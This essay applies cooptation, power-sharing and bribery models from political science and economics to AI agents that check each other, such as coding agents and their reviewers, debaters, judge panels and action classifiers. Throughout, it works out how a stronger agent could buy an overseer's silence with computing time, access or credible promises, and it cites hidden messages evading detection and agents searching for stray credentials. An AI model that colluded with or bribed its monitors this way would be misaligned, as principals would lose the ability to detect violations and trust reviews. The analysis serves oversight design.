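# Cooptation among AI agents of unequal power

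## What cooptation is and how AI systems check each other

In cooptation, a stronger party wins the support or silence of potential opponents by giving them benefits instead of using force. Sociologists and political scientists have studied it for decades, mostly in public agencies and dictatorships. It matters for AI now because developers let AI systems check one another's work, and the system being checked can be more capable than the one checking it.

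Suppose a company runs a capable coding agent that writes changes to its software, and a smaller, cheaper model that must review and approve each change before it goes live. The reviewer detects that one change breaks a security rule. The coding agent also divides a computing budget among the project's other systems. The reviewer is short of computing time, and the company scores it on how many reviews it completes. The coding agent gives it a larger share of the budget, and the reviewer approves the change. Nobody threatened the reviewer or told it anything false, and the company doesn't know about the exchange.

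The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf both systems are supposed to act. The reviewer is an overseer, whose job is to check another agent's work and report or block violations. The coding agent is the dominant agent, with clearly more resources, capability or authority than those it deals with. The extra computing time is a side payment, meaning anything of value that one agent transfers to another, outside the principal's rules, to change the other's behaviour. Saying that the reviewer "wants" computing time means only that it acts to get it, and the argument does not depend on whether an AI has feelings.

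### The idea before AI

The American sociologist Philip Selznick wrote the classic study of cooptation, *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency. The agency brought powerful local farming interests into its decisions. This won the agency their support and gave them influence over its policy. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter that builds on Selznick's work, describes leaders who invite others to share power while trying to keep their own position.

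Later work on dictatorships narrowed the idea. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, attributes the survival of autocracies to legitimation, repression and cooptation. Legitimation wins support among ordinary citizens. Repression holds back the opposition with physical sanctions or the threat of them. Cooptation ties "strategically-relevant actors", chiefly military and business elites, to the ruling elite, so that they put their resources at its service and do not use their power to obstruct it. All this usually takes a constant supply of money and power from outside. Gerschewski compares the regime to a plate spinner, whose plates fall once the spinning stops, and regards self-sustaining arrangements as possible but rarer.

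Like the general or the industrialist, an AI overseer can obstruct, and the stronger party has to deal with that somehow. But a developer can retrain, copy or replace an overseer overnight, and can often read everything it writes, which no dictator's rival could do to the army.

### Neighbouring practices

Coercion works by attaching a penalty to refusal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, gives the example of one system hacking another to limit its resources. Coercion is harder to distinguish from cooptation once the weaker agent depends on resources the stronger one supplies. If the coding agent has been topping up the reviewer's computing time for months and then makes further supply conditional on approval, the message could be read as an offer or a threat. A sensible baseline is what the principal's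 rules entitle the reviewer to. It is coercion to withhold computing time from that allotment, but withholding extra time only withdraws an inducement. Real regimes use both methods. In Gerschewski's account, Burma's junta reserved profitable domains for its officers and also collected incriminating evidence against them.

Persuasion changes what the overseer believes about the work itself, and AI developers already guard against it. For example, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier allows or blocks the agent's riskier actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Information is harder to classify because it can both persuade a reviewer and benefit it. A coding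 agent might send the reviewer a list of known bugs that speeds up the reviewer's other work and also makes the disputed change look safe. The test is whether the reviewer would still have approved the change if the list had been useless for anything else.

A false promise falls between cooptation and deception. Suppose the dominant agent promises a reviewer computing time next week in exchange for approval, then never provides it. The reviewer acted for a benefit, as a coopted overseer does, but was deceived about receiving it. The trick may fail a second time if the reviewer remembers the first. For lasting influence, the dominant agent needs to either provide the benefit in advance or make a credible promise, one it will still have reason to keep when the time comes.

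Collusion is cooperation between agents against the interests or rules of their principal. It requires neither unequal power nor a reward. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. As an example of collusion, they cite German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two sellers rose by 28% after adaptive pricing software spread, which strongly suggests the programs had learned not to undercut each other. Cooptation is collusion in which a stronger party rewards a weaker one for cooperating. Two copies of the same model that approve each other's changes without scrutiny collude as equals. If one copy also assigns the other its tasks, the favours may still look mutual, but only the copy assigning the tasks can stop without much risk.

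Ordinary trade and delegation also involve transfers between unequal agents, and the principal's rules permit them. In Claude Code, for example, a lead agent can hand part of a job to a subagent. The lead agent's instruction appears to the subagent where a user's message would, so any task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs a check at handover. Suppose the lead agent asks a subagent to test the lead agent's work and also sets the subagent's budget. Setting the budget is routine, but making it depend on a favourable verdict would be cooptation, even if the amount were the same.

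### What loyalty can mean

Calling an overseer "loyal" may mean that it keeps silent, that it actively helps, or that its support continues after the payment ends. Gerschewski's definition of cooptation includes both silence and help, since the coopted actor refrains from obstructing the elite and also works for it. An AI reviewer keeps silent by failing to mention a flaw. It could actively help by writing a favourable report, altering a log or arguing down another reviewer. Active help requires more of the reviewer and probably leaves more evidence.

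Gerschewski applies a distinction from the political scientist David Easton to citizens' support for a regime. Citizens give specific support in return for having their demands met. Diffuse support is for what the regime is or represents, and it comes from ideology, religion, tradition or a leader's charisma. Only diffuse support could be expected to last after the regime runs out of money. To find something like it in an AI overseer, an experimenter would have to stop the payments, make sure the overseer had no reason to expect more, and watch what it does next. An overseer that approves bad work while it is still being paid provides much weaker evidence of diffuse support.

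### How AI systems check each other

Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other. The proposals differ in how they prevent cooperation and in which kind of loyalty a dominant agent would have to win.

Code review is the most visible example of AI systems checking each other. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a proposed change is called a pull request. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents in public records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Of these, 248,641 received at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some overlap. AI reviews of these pull requests rose from fewer than a hundred in the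 first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. The obvious reason to automate review is the volume of pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises findings by Duma and colleagues that many AI-written pull requests get no review at all, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing.

The arrangement assumes that the reviewer's verdict does not depend on who wrote the code, and that reviewer and author do not share the same blind spots. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not test the second assumption, because the public records seldom reveal the underlying models and contain no list of true defects. Their counts give no sign that products review their own changes more leniently, since three of four reviewing products left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on changes from the same product. But a reviewer can comment at length on style and still miss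 a security hole. A dominant author would need only the reviewer's silence in a repository where changes go through unless someone objects, but would need its active help where approval is compulsory.

Other overseers check actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons for having an AI do this. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid professionals, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. People stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the AI classifier stopped it 89% of the time, and people did worse as they saw more requests. This is a fair argument for the switch, since an inattentive human overseer is hardly better for the user than a bribed one. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode.

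Here the classifier's independence comes from its design. The version Anthropic first described ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the company's most capable model. The classifier doesn't see the agent's prose, so the agent can't use it to make offers or arguments. It does see the text of commands, which leaves the agent a narrow way to communicate with it. Its known weakness is misjudgement. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic reported no sign in practice of agents pursuing goals of their own.

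*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents check each other by arguing over a question before a human judge, with each agent trained to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge may know far less than either debater, because each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, if one agent recommends Bali for a holiday, the other might object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first might reply that an express service takes two weeks.

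Debate has a built-in defence against deals. It is a zero-sum game: whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues observe that optimal play therefore stays the same even if the agents remember earlier debates, since there is no surplus to share. A side payment from outside the game can create one. Say that debater B agrees to overlook a flaw, which raises A's chance of winning by *d* and lowers B's by *d*. In return A hands over something that costs A *c* and is worth *v* to B, both measured in the same units as winning. Both come out ahead whenever

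*c* < *d* < *v*.

If A can offer only a share of its winnings, *c* equals *v* and no such deal exists. But *c* may be tiny and *v* large if A has computing time to spare and B has almost none. Inequality between the agents can thus make *c* small relative to *v*, and a training scheme that fixes the rewards for winning does not by itself prevent such deals.

Judges can be coopted too, including the AI judges that developers would like to use because human time is expensive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of the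 usual threshold for statistical significance. A weak overseer can be unreliable even when no one bribes it, as in this study, so experiments on cooptation have to subtract the errors it would make anyway.

Panels of AI judges are supposed to dilute the errors of any one member. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem: if each voter is right more often than not and all vote independently, a majority grows more reliable as the group grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven families to work on judging how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The number of effectively independent votes is

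*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, nine judges amount to 2.18 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Other tests agree. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from panels of three to seven AI judges, and in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) no jury clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven test sets.

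These studies measured honest mistakes. To corrupt a majority of nine judges, a dominant agent would still have to win over five. But if the judges are as alike in how they respond to offers as in the mistakes they make, the agent would need to find only one offer that works.

### What one AI could pay another

AI agents have no salaries, but they already handle things that help other agents do what their behaviour pursues.

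| Payment | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Task success or score | Fixing the reviewer's own failing task, or passing its work in return | The principal sets the scoring; agents affect it by doing or grading work |
| Computing budget | More processing time or more subagents | The principal, or a lead agent that divides the budget |
| Information | Test answers, or warning of an inspection | Whichever agent holds it |
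| Access | A password or wider permissions | The principal; also any agent that has obtained a credential |
| Continued operation | Leaving a process running | The principal; also any agent with rights over the machines |
| Promises | A favourable review next time | The promising agent, for as long as it runs and remembers |

The principal nominally controls most of this list, but agents can acquire more than it meant to give them. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching through files for other credentials. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs, and Anthropic's classifier stopped it. Both agents were trying to finish a task, and neither was offering anything to another agent, but an agent could use a found credential or the power to end a process in a trade.

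Researchers have also built systems in which learning agents reward each other directly to encourage cooperation. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues judged that these methods were still limited to fairly simple agents and had not yet carried over to agents built on language models.

A principal can fix budgets, separate permissions and keep scoring out of agents' hands. Controlling the information that agents share is harder, because they can hide it in innocent-looking text. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed concealed messages without detection 26% of the time. Promises are easy to make, so the weaker agent has little reason to rely on them unless it can punish a breach. Models of power-sharing address this problem. The weaker agent's position also depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it refuses the deal, including any reward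 for reporting the offer. The principal can set that reward, but it can't set how generous the dominant agent is.

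## Formal models of how a ruler buys support

A dominant agent that wants a weaker agent's help must offer it more than it would get by refusing. If the reward comes only after the help, the promise must also be credible, because nobody will enforce it. For example, a reviewer that never receives its promised computing time can't expect the principal to enforce a deal that the principal forbids.

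Political scientists have studied the same difficulty in dictatorships. In a book on how dictators keep power, Svolik (2012) distinguishes the threat from the masses from the threat from the elites with whom the dictator rules. Elites help in return for a share of the spoils, but once they have helped, the dictator is tempted to keep everything. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a review of this literature, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) take up Svolik's premise that dictatorships lack an independent authority that can enforce agreements between their main actors. Much of the modelling is about what else could enforce them.

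### An illustration with numbers

The following example is invented, and its numbers do not come from real AI systems. A dominant agent gains *R* in every period in which an overseer helps it, and it pays the overseer *b* at the end of the period. If the dominant agent ever fails to pay, the overseer opposes it in every later period and each time spoils that period's gain with probability *p*. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the dominant agent puts on a gain one period later. It can also stand for the chance that the two agents meet again next period, in which case *d* = 0.9 means ten periods together on average.

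An agent that always pays earns *R* − *b* per period, worth (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *d*) in total. One that cheats keeps the whole of *R* once and then expects (1 − *p*)*R* in each later period, a total of *R* + *d*(1 − *p*)*R*/(1 − *d*). Paying is at least as good as cheating when

*b* ≤ *d* · *p* · *R*.

Let *R* be 100, *d* 0.9 and the overseer's outside option 20 per period. An overseer that spoils the gain 30% of the time can trust promises of up to 27. One that spoils it 10% of the time can trust promises of up to only 9, which is less than its outside option. The dominant agent can therefore win only the stronger overseer's support with a promise. Keeping a promise of 20 per period is worth 800 to the dominant agent in either case, while breaking it is worth 730 with the stronger overseer and 910 with the weaker one.

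If the dominant agent pays up front, the overseer doesn't have to trust it, but the overseer can take the money and report the violation anyway. Suppose doing so earns the overseer the 20 on top of the payment, and only its outside option from then on. With the same *d*, the overseer refrains from reporting only when *b* is at least 20/*d*, or 22.2. The dominant agent will pay no more than *p* · *R*, the expected loss it avoids when the overseer doesn't oppose it.

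| Payment | *d* | Most it will pay the stronger overseer | Most it will pay the weaker overseer | Least either overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards | 0.9 | 27 | 9 | 20 |
| Up front | 0.9 | 30 | 10 | 22.2 |
| Afterwards | 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Up front | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

When both agents have the same discount factor, the timing of payment doesn't change which deals work, because both arrangements work exactly when the outside option is at most *d* · *p* · *R*. Timing matters when one agent has a longer future than the other, because the deal should then depend on the longer-lived agent's good faith. A long-running coding agent and a short-lived reviewer therefore do better if the coding agent pays afterwards.

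So far both overseers have had the same outside option, but a stronger overseer probably earns more by reporting, since more of its reports succeed. Suppose the principal pays *w* for each report that stops a violation and nothing otherwise, so that the outside option is *p* · *w*. Then *p* cancels, and a promise works whenever *w* is at most *d* · *R*, here 90, regardless of the overseer's strength. At *w* = 60 the stronger overseer needs 18 and the weaker one needs 6, and the dominant agent can credibly promise both amounts. The order can even reverse. If the outside option is 4 for the weaker overseer and 36 for the stronger, the dominant agent can credibly promise enough only to the weaker one.

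The dominant agent's promises are less credible when the agents expect to interact for fewer periods. With an outside option of 20, it can buy the stronger overseer only if *d* is at least two-thirds, which means an average of three periods together. If both agents know which period is the last, no promise is credible. The dominant agent has no reason to pay in that period, so the overseer has no reason to help in it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. The overseer also needs memory. If it starts each session with no record of earlier ones, it cannot punish a breach, so the largest credible promise falls to zero even at *d* = 0.9.

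### Supporters who can compare notes

A ruler usually needs several supporters and can cheat some while paying the rest. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) presents a version of this problem that goes back to the economist Roger Myerson. A ruler faces a challenge in each of two periods and needs help from two notables. The ruler survives if both help, may survive if one helps, and falls if neither does. After the first challenge, the ruler decides whom to pay.

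For example, suppose each round of help costs each of two notables 8, and the ruler's survival to the end is worth 10 to each notable and 15 to the ruler. A notable who helps twice spends 16 to gain 10, and so needs a wage of 6. Paying both leaves the ruler with 15 − 12 = 3. If one notable alone can save the ruler 70% of the time, paying only one leaves an average of 0.7 × 15 − 6 = 4.5. The ruler therefore cheats one of them, and notables who foresee this won't help in the first place. If both sit in a legislature where each can see what the other receives, they can agree to withdraw together if either goes unpaid. Cheating then gains the ruler nothing, so the promise to pay becomes credible.

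With these numbers, the legislature changes the outcome only when a single notable's chance of saving the ruler is between 60% and 80%. Below 60%, the ruler needs both notables too much to cheat either one. Above 80%, each notable would help in the second period regardless of what the ruler had paid.

The model implies that a dominant agent can co-opt a panel of AI reviewers with promises more easily when they can see one another's dealings with it, because it cannot break a promise to one without the others noticing. But the channel that shows them these dealings could also carry a warning to the principal, so the model does not support isolating reviewers as a general rule.

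In Boix and Svolik's model in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, the balance of power decides whether a rebellion happens. They doubt that shared expectations decide it when the stakes are so high. Institutions matter in the model because they let allies monitor the ruler. Income fails in some periods, and only the ruler knows when. Unpaid allies can't tell a crisis from theft, so to deter theft they have to threaten rebellion whenever the money stops. That threat can topple an honest ruler in a bad year. A council that reviews the accounts lets allies see whether the ruler stole the money.

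Suppose the ruler has promised allies 40% of income, income arrives in 60% of periods, and a rebellion succeeds half the time. Without a council, the ruler keeps the promise only if *d* is at least 0.8, and even an honest ruler faces a 20% risk of overthrow in every period. With a council, the threshold falls to 0.69 and an honest ruler no longer faces that risk. If income never failed, the two thresholds would be identical, so the council's only contribution in this model is monitoring. An AI reviewer would face the same doubt as the allies if a coding agent told it that the project had run out of computing time this week.

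Boix and Svolik also raise the stakes of punishment. In the overseer illustration, successful opposition costs the dominant agent one period's gain. In their model it ends the ruler's reign. With steady income, their condition in the illustration's symbols becomes

*b* ≤ *R* · *dp* / (1 − *d* + *dp*),

and the largest credible promise rises from 27 to 73 for the stronger overseer and from 9 to 47 for the weaker one. An overseer with a 10% chance of getting the dominant agent shut down for good can therefore trust a promise well above its outside option of 20. The conclusion that weak overseers are hard to buy on promises thus holds only where exposure is a setback the dominant agent survives. Harsher penalties for the dominant agent make its bribes more believable, although they may also deter it from breaking the rules at all.

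This depends on the allies still being able to remove the ruler. Suppose a ruling coalition needs 60% of the power. A ruler who holds 20% needs allies with another 40%, and half of them must defect to bring the ruler down. A ruler who holds 30% needs allies with only another 30%, and two-thirds of them must defect. As the ruler grows stronger, rebellion becomes less likely to succeed, and past some point a council can no longer sustain the agreement. Boix and Svolik point to the Soviet Politburo under Stalin, which kept its formal rules after the purges but no longer constrained him.

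### Why a payment on the spot may buy nothing

Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, sets out a game in which a dictator can't buy off a rival. The rival first decides whether to build a subversive organisation. The dictator then decides whether to pay, and finally the rival decides whether to rebel. The dictator pays nothing to a rival who has no organisation, because that rival is harmless. A rival who has built one keeps the payment even after rebelling, so the payment can't affect the decision to rebel.

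For example, suppose office is worth 100. The organisation gives the rival 20 without a fight, while a rebellion costs 10 and succeeds 40% of the time. Rebelling brings 30 on average and holding back brings 20. A bribe paid up front adds the same amount to both, so the rival still does better by rebelling. Up-front payment could work in the overseer illustration only because the overseer stood to lose later payments, and Magaloni's game is played once, so it has none. Loyal friends get nothing, which gives them a reason to become dangerous.

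Magaloni's solution is a political party that controls appointments. The dictator gives up the power to choose who rises, and members who stay loyal can expect better posts over time. The arrangement is credible only if the party really controls access to those posts, delivers the promotions and looks likely to last. Her example is Mexico, where the ruling party's founder ruled out his own re-election and presidents changed every six years, so rivals had a reason to wait their turn. Multiparty elections strengthen insiders further, because a disappointed faction can run against the dictator instead of attempting a coup.

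Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski explained legislatures as a way for dictators to co-opt opponents by giving them seats and some influence over policy. Magaloni objects that a seat gives its holder little power, so nothing stops the dictator from ignoring the holder once the danger has passed. The objection applies to AI agents too. A scheduler that hands out computing time by a fixed rule could make a dominant agent's promises credible, but only if that agent cannot rewrite the rule.

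### Sharing power, and the danger of arming the recipient

Meng and colleagues define a power-sharing deal as one that shares spoils and also shifts power towards the recipient, so that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. They call a deal without that shift a pure spoils transfer. Their example is the Gulf oil states, where citizens receive well-paid public jobs for staying out of political organisation but gain no power over the ruler. A dominant agent that gives a reviewer more processing time is making a pure transfer. It would share power by giving the reviewer lasting permission to suspend the dominant agent's processes.

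Meng and colleagues describe a catch-22 that arises where institutions are weak. A ruler needs institutions to make a promise credible, but a promise to hand over influence through institutions the ruler can easily close is not credible. Robert Powell, one of Meng's coauthors, modelled a ruler who can work to stop a deal from taking hold, and found that the challenger refuses any deal if this sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Where institutions are strong, the risk is instead that a small concession grows until the ruler has lost more than intended.

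The remaining way to make a promise credible is to give the recipient the means to fight for it. A rival who runs the defence ministry can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to take the job away, but can also stage one unprovoked. This added danger is called the threat-enhancing effect. Meng and colleagues therefore expect a ruler to share power only if the challenger can punish exclusion and will not attack once included, and the ruler is willing to accept less. Medieval merchants could punish a king without violence by hiding their wealth, and many monarchs granted them representation in return for taxes.

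Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, shows how the effect can prevent a deal that would have kept the peace. The opposition in this model can revolt only now and then, and one-off payments at those moments are too infrequent to satisfy it. The ruler can offer a permanent share of the spoils, but the offer also raises the opposition's chance of winning a revolt. The ruler then prefers to share power only if

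(rise in the opposition's chance of winning) × (1 − *m*) ≤ *m*,

where *m* is the fraction of output that fighting destroys.

Suppose fighting destroys a quarter of output and the opposition would win 60% of revolts if the ruler didn't share power. Refusing to share then leaves the ruler with 0.4 × 0.75, or 30% of output on average. If sharing power raises the opposition's chance of winning to 80%, the ruler has to give it 0.8 × 0.75, or 60% of output, to keep the peace, and keeps 40%. If sharing raises the chance to 95%, the ruler would keep only about 29% and prefers to fight. Both sides would do better if the opposition could credibly promise not to exploit its new strength, but it now has the same difficulty making credible promises that the ruler had.

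The overseer illustration leads to a similar result if opposition again takes away only single periods' gains from the dominant agent. The dominant agent could make a promise of 20 credible to the weaker overseer by granting enough access to raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.3. After handing over the 20, it would keep 80 per period, compared with an average of 90 if it granted no access and tolerated the overseer's opposition. Granting access is worthwhile only when the overseer's outside option lies between *d* · *p* · *R* and *p* · *R*, here between 9 and 10. At *d* = 0.5, that range widens to between 5 and 10. Power-sharing is therefore most useful to a dominant agent when the two have little future together, and even then mainly with overseers that have low outside options.

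Paine also considers a version in which the ruler occasionally gets a chance to cancel the deal. The players respond only to present conditions, not to past conduct, so the ruler cancels at every chance. The opposition's strength then has a second use, because it makes these chances less frequent, and under some conditions this alone makes the deal worth accepting. The result is relevant to AI agents that forget. A reviewer with no memory cannot retaliate for a broken bargain, but if its standing instructions are to block changes to its own budget, access granted weeks ago will still protect its payment.

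### Replaceable supporters

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed, explains why some supporters are cheap to buy. The selectorate is the set of *S* people who could become part of a ruler's support base. The winning coalition is the *W* members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. In Gehlbach and colleagues' simplified version, the ruler and a challenger each have revenue *R* to spend, and the challenger tries to outbid the ruler.

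If revenue *R* is 100 and the coalition has *W* = 5 members, a challenger can promise each member at most 20. But the challenger may replace a defector after taking power, and the chance of ending up in the final coalition is *W*/*S*, where *S* is the size of the selectorate. With a selectorate of 50, that chance is one in ten, so the promise of 20 is worth 2. The ruler can hold the coalition by paying each member 2, and keeps 90. With a selectorate of 10, the payment rises to 10 each and the ruler keeps 50. In general, each member receives *R*/*S* and the ruler keeps *R*(1 − *W*/*S*).

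Interchangeable copies of an AI model look like an extreme case of the selectorate model, with a huge pool of possible reviewers and approval needed from only a few. But the dominant agent can offer reviewers less only because its rival's promise of a reward is unreliable. If a principal commits in advance to rewarding whichever reviewer reports a bribe, that uncertainty is gone, and the dominant agent has to match the reward in full. Meng and colleagues class the selectorate model as a pure spoils transfer, since a supporter rewarded in one round gains no protection against being dropped in the next.

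A dominant agent may also fail to buy allies because it is too strong to be trusted, even when it has plenty to offer. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which members of a coalition can eliminate others whenever they are jointly stronger, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Suppose four members have power 3, 4, 5 and 10. In any group of three, the strongest could overpower the other two combined, so nobody can safely join it. The three weaker members, with a combined power of 12, remove the strongest and then leave one another alone, because any two who turned on the third would next face each other, and the weaker of the pair would lose. If a fifth member with power 20 is added to the original four, all five can coexist.

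### Buying a leader without the followers

The models so far treat each supporter as a single decision-maker. Buckles's dissertation on African party politics, *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* (2017), instead distinguishes between the leader and the activists of the party that the ruler is trying to buy. In a chapter adapted from the article *Internal Opposition Dynamics and Restraints on Authoritarian Control* (2017), the leader depends on activists to make protest more effective and help the party survive repression. But the activists hate the regime and leave if the leader joins it. In Togo in 2010, thousands of members of the main opposition party protested against their leader after he accepted cabinet posts for the party.

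Let *φ*, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the activist base. A leader who mobilises against the regime stays in politics for another period with probability *φ*. One who accepts an offer stays with probability 1 − *φ*, because a strong base is more likely to bring the party down when it walks out. If mobilising yields a net gain *g* in each period, the smallest acceptable offer is

*g*(1 − *d* + *dφ*) / (1 − *dφ*).

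Suppose all the spoils of office are worth 1, *g* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.9. The leader would accept no less than 0.14 when *φ* is 0.2, 0.40 when it is 0.5, and 0.79 when it is 0.7. If *φ* is above about 0.76, the leader would refuse even all the spoils. At the other end, a ruler has no reason to make an offer to a party too weak to be a threat. Cooptation therefore happens in the middle range, where a party is strong enough to be worth coopting but its leader does not depend too heavily on the people who would walk out.

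Buckles then adds a second leader who could take over after a deal. Strong activists also limit what a new leader can collect from the regime, so the post is worth less to a rival. The leader then has less fear of a challenge and may be more willing to collude, which would weaken the check a rival might be expected to provide.

The closest AI parallel is a lead reviewer that coordinates several subagents. Coopting the lead brings in the whole team only if the lead controls what the subagents report. If each subagent can report directly to the principal, a coopted lead is like a party leader whose activists have walked out. But a lead that writes the subagents' instructions and merges their reports can bring them along without their knowing about any deal, which no party leader could do with angry activists.

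### Assumptions that may fail for AI agents

All these models concern people and organisations, and each takes the players' preferences as fixed. Buckles, for instance, assumes that no concession can reduce the activists' hostility to the regime. But a developer can change an AI overseer's preferences by retraining it, and new instructions can change what it pursues from one task to the next, so a deal that attracts it today may not attract it tomorrow. The deal itself might also change preferences. If training rewards a reviewer for approving changes, repeated rewards could create a habit of approval that continues after the rewards stop, whereas in the formal models help ends when the reason for it ends.

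The discount factor also fits AI agents poorly. For a dictator, it reflects patience and the odds of survival. For an AI agent, it depends mostly on how the principal deploys it, including how long it runs and whether it meets the same partner again. Memory also varies. One reviewer may lose everything at the end of a session, while another reads a shared log of every past exchange. With such a log, a fresh copy could punish a breach it never experienced. It is unclear whether a copy would treat a promise made to its predecessor as made to itself, which determines whether the relationship lasts for one session or for as long as the model stays in use.

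The overseer must also be willing to carry out its threat to punish the dominant agent. In the illustration, it is willing because reporting earns it the outside option. But an overseer that has already approved bad changes may expose itself by reporting. If the principal replaces any overseer caught taking payments, a bought overseer may do best to stay silent even after the dominant agent cheats. A dominant agent that knows this has less reason to pay, so its promises of payment in the next period become less credible. However, it may no longer need to pay an overseer that has compromised itself.

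Software agents can also get around the credibility problem in ways that human rulers cannot. A dominant agent could write a program that releases computing time as soon as a reviewer gives its approval, and let the reviewer inspect the program first. If the reviewer can verify that nobody will alter the program, the deal can work without any memory of past dealings or the prospect of many future ones. The models also assume that players take whichever action benefits them most, but a language model may refuse an advantageous offer because its developer trained it to, or return a favour without expecting another.

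## Formal models of bribing an overseer

Unlike a dictator's generals, an AI overseer answers to a principal other than the briber. The principal can pay for honest reports, decide how many overseers must approve an action, and limit what the briber sees. Economists have modelled these choices since the 1980s, mostly for inspectors, auditors and committees. Their models calculate how large a bribe it takes to keep an overseer silent. For a panel, that amount depends less on the number of overseers than on how the principal combines their verdicts.

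### A supervisor in the middle

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an organisation with three levels. An agent at the bottom does the work, and the principal at the top cannot see how hard the agent tries. A supervisor in between learns something about the agent's effort and writes a report. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, a production engineer checks a sample for faults, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

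If the worker and the engineer can't trade favours, the owner can pay the engineer a flat salary, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and pay the worker less when the report shows many faults. This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. The worker loses money for each reported fault and the engineer loses nothing by leaving it out, so a small favour is enough to get a clean report. Docking the engineer's pay for faults makes matters worse, because then both men gain by hiding them. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the engineer is useless and the owner would not hire one.

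The engineer becomes useful again if the owner later observes something that depends on true quality, such as customer returns, and ties the engineer's pay to it. A company could likewise score an AI reviewer on the outages caused by changes it approved. But outages have many causes, and a flaw can stay hidden until after the company has stopped using the reviewer.

For convenience, Tirole models side payments as money, but he expects most real ones to be favours, because cash leaves evidence. Workers reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining, and defence contractors hire officials who dealt with them. The principal may see the favour but be unable to prove what it was for, since the contractor can say that the official was the best candidate. A coding agent that gives a reviewer more computing time has a similar excuse if the reviewer has a real backlog.

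Such a bargain mostly depends on repeated dealings. The worker has an advantage over the owner in these dealings because he knows his own effort and often what the engineer saw, so he can tell whether the engineer kept the deal. The owner can hardly tell whether the engineer was honest. Tirole therefore sees a case for keeping these relationships short, as organisations do when they use outside consultants or civil servants who move between offices. The drawback is that newcomers know less about the work. A company can easily assign a fresh AI reviewer to every change, but that reviewer won't know the history of the code, and rotation achieves little if all the reviewers read a shared log of past favours.

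Tirole also suggests giving the supervisor a fixed sum to divide among several agents, so that giving one agent more leaves less for the others. Similarly, an AI reviewer that has to rank ten changes can't rate them all as excellent, though it can still favour one author.

### What a report has to be worth

The company could instead pay the reviewer for each flaw it reports. Let *L* be what a report costs the coding agent, and *e* the value to the reviewer of each unit that the coding agent gives up. The coding agent will pay up to *L* for silence, which is worth *e* · *L* to the reviewer, so the reviewer reports only if the reward *w* satisfies

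*w* ≥ *e* · *L*.

With *L* = 100 and *e* = 0.6, the reward must be at least 60. Secret transfers between people usually lose value, because a favour is worth less than cash or because hiding the transfer takes effort, and this loss lowers the reward the principal must offer. Between unequal AI agents, as in the debate example, *e* may be greater than 1, because computing time worth 100 to the coding agent could be worth 300 to the reviewer. The company can respond by also giving the reward as computing time, or by giving the reviewer enough computing time from the start.

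The company could also reduce *L*. Laffont and Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, find that organisations respond to the danger of captured regulators by reducing the stakes interest groups have in regulation. A milder penalty for a reported flaw makes silence less valuable to the coding agent, but also gives it less reason to avoid flaws.

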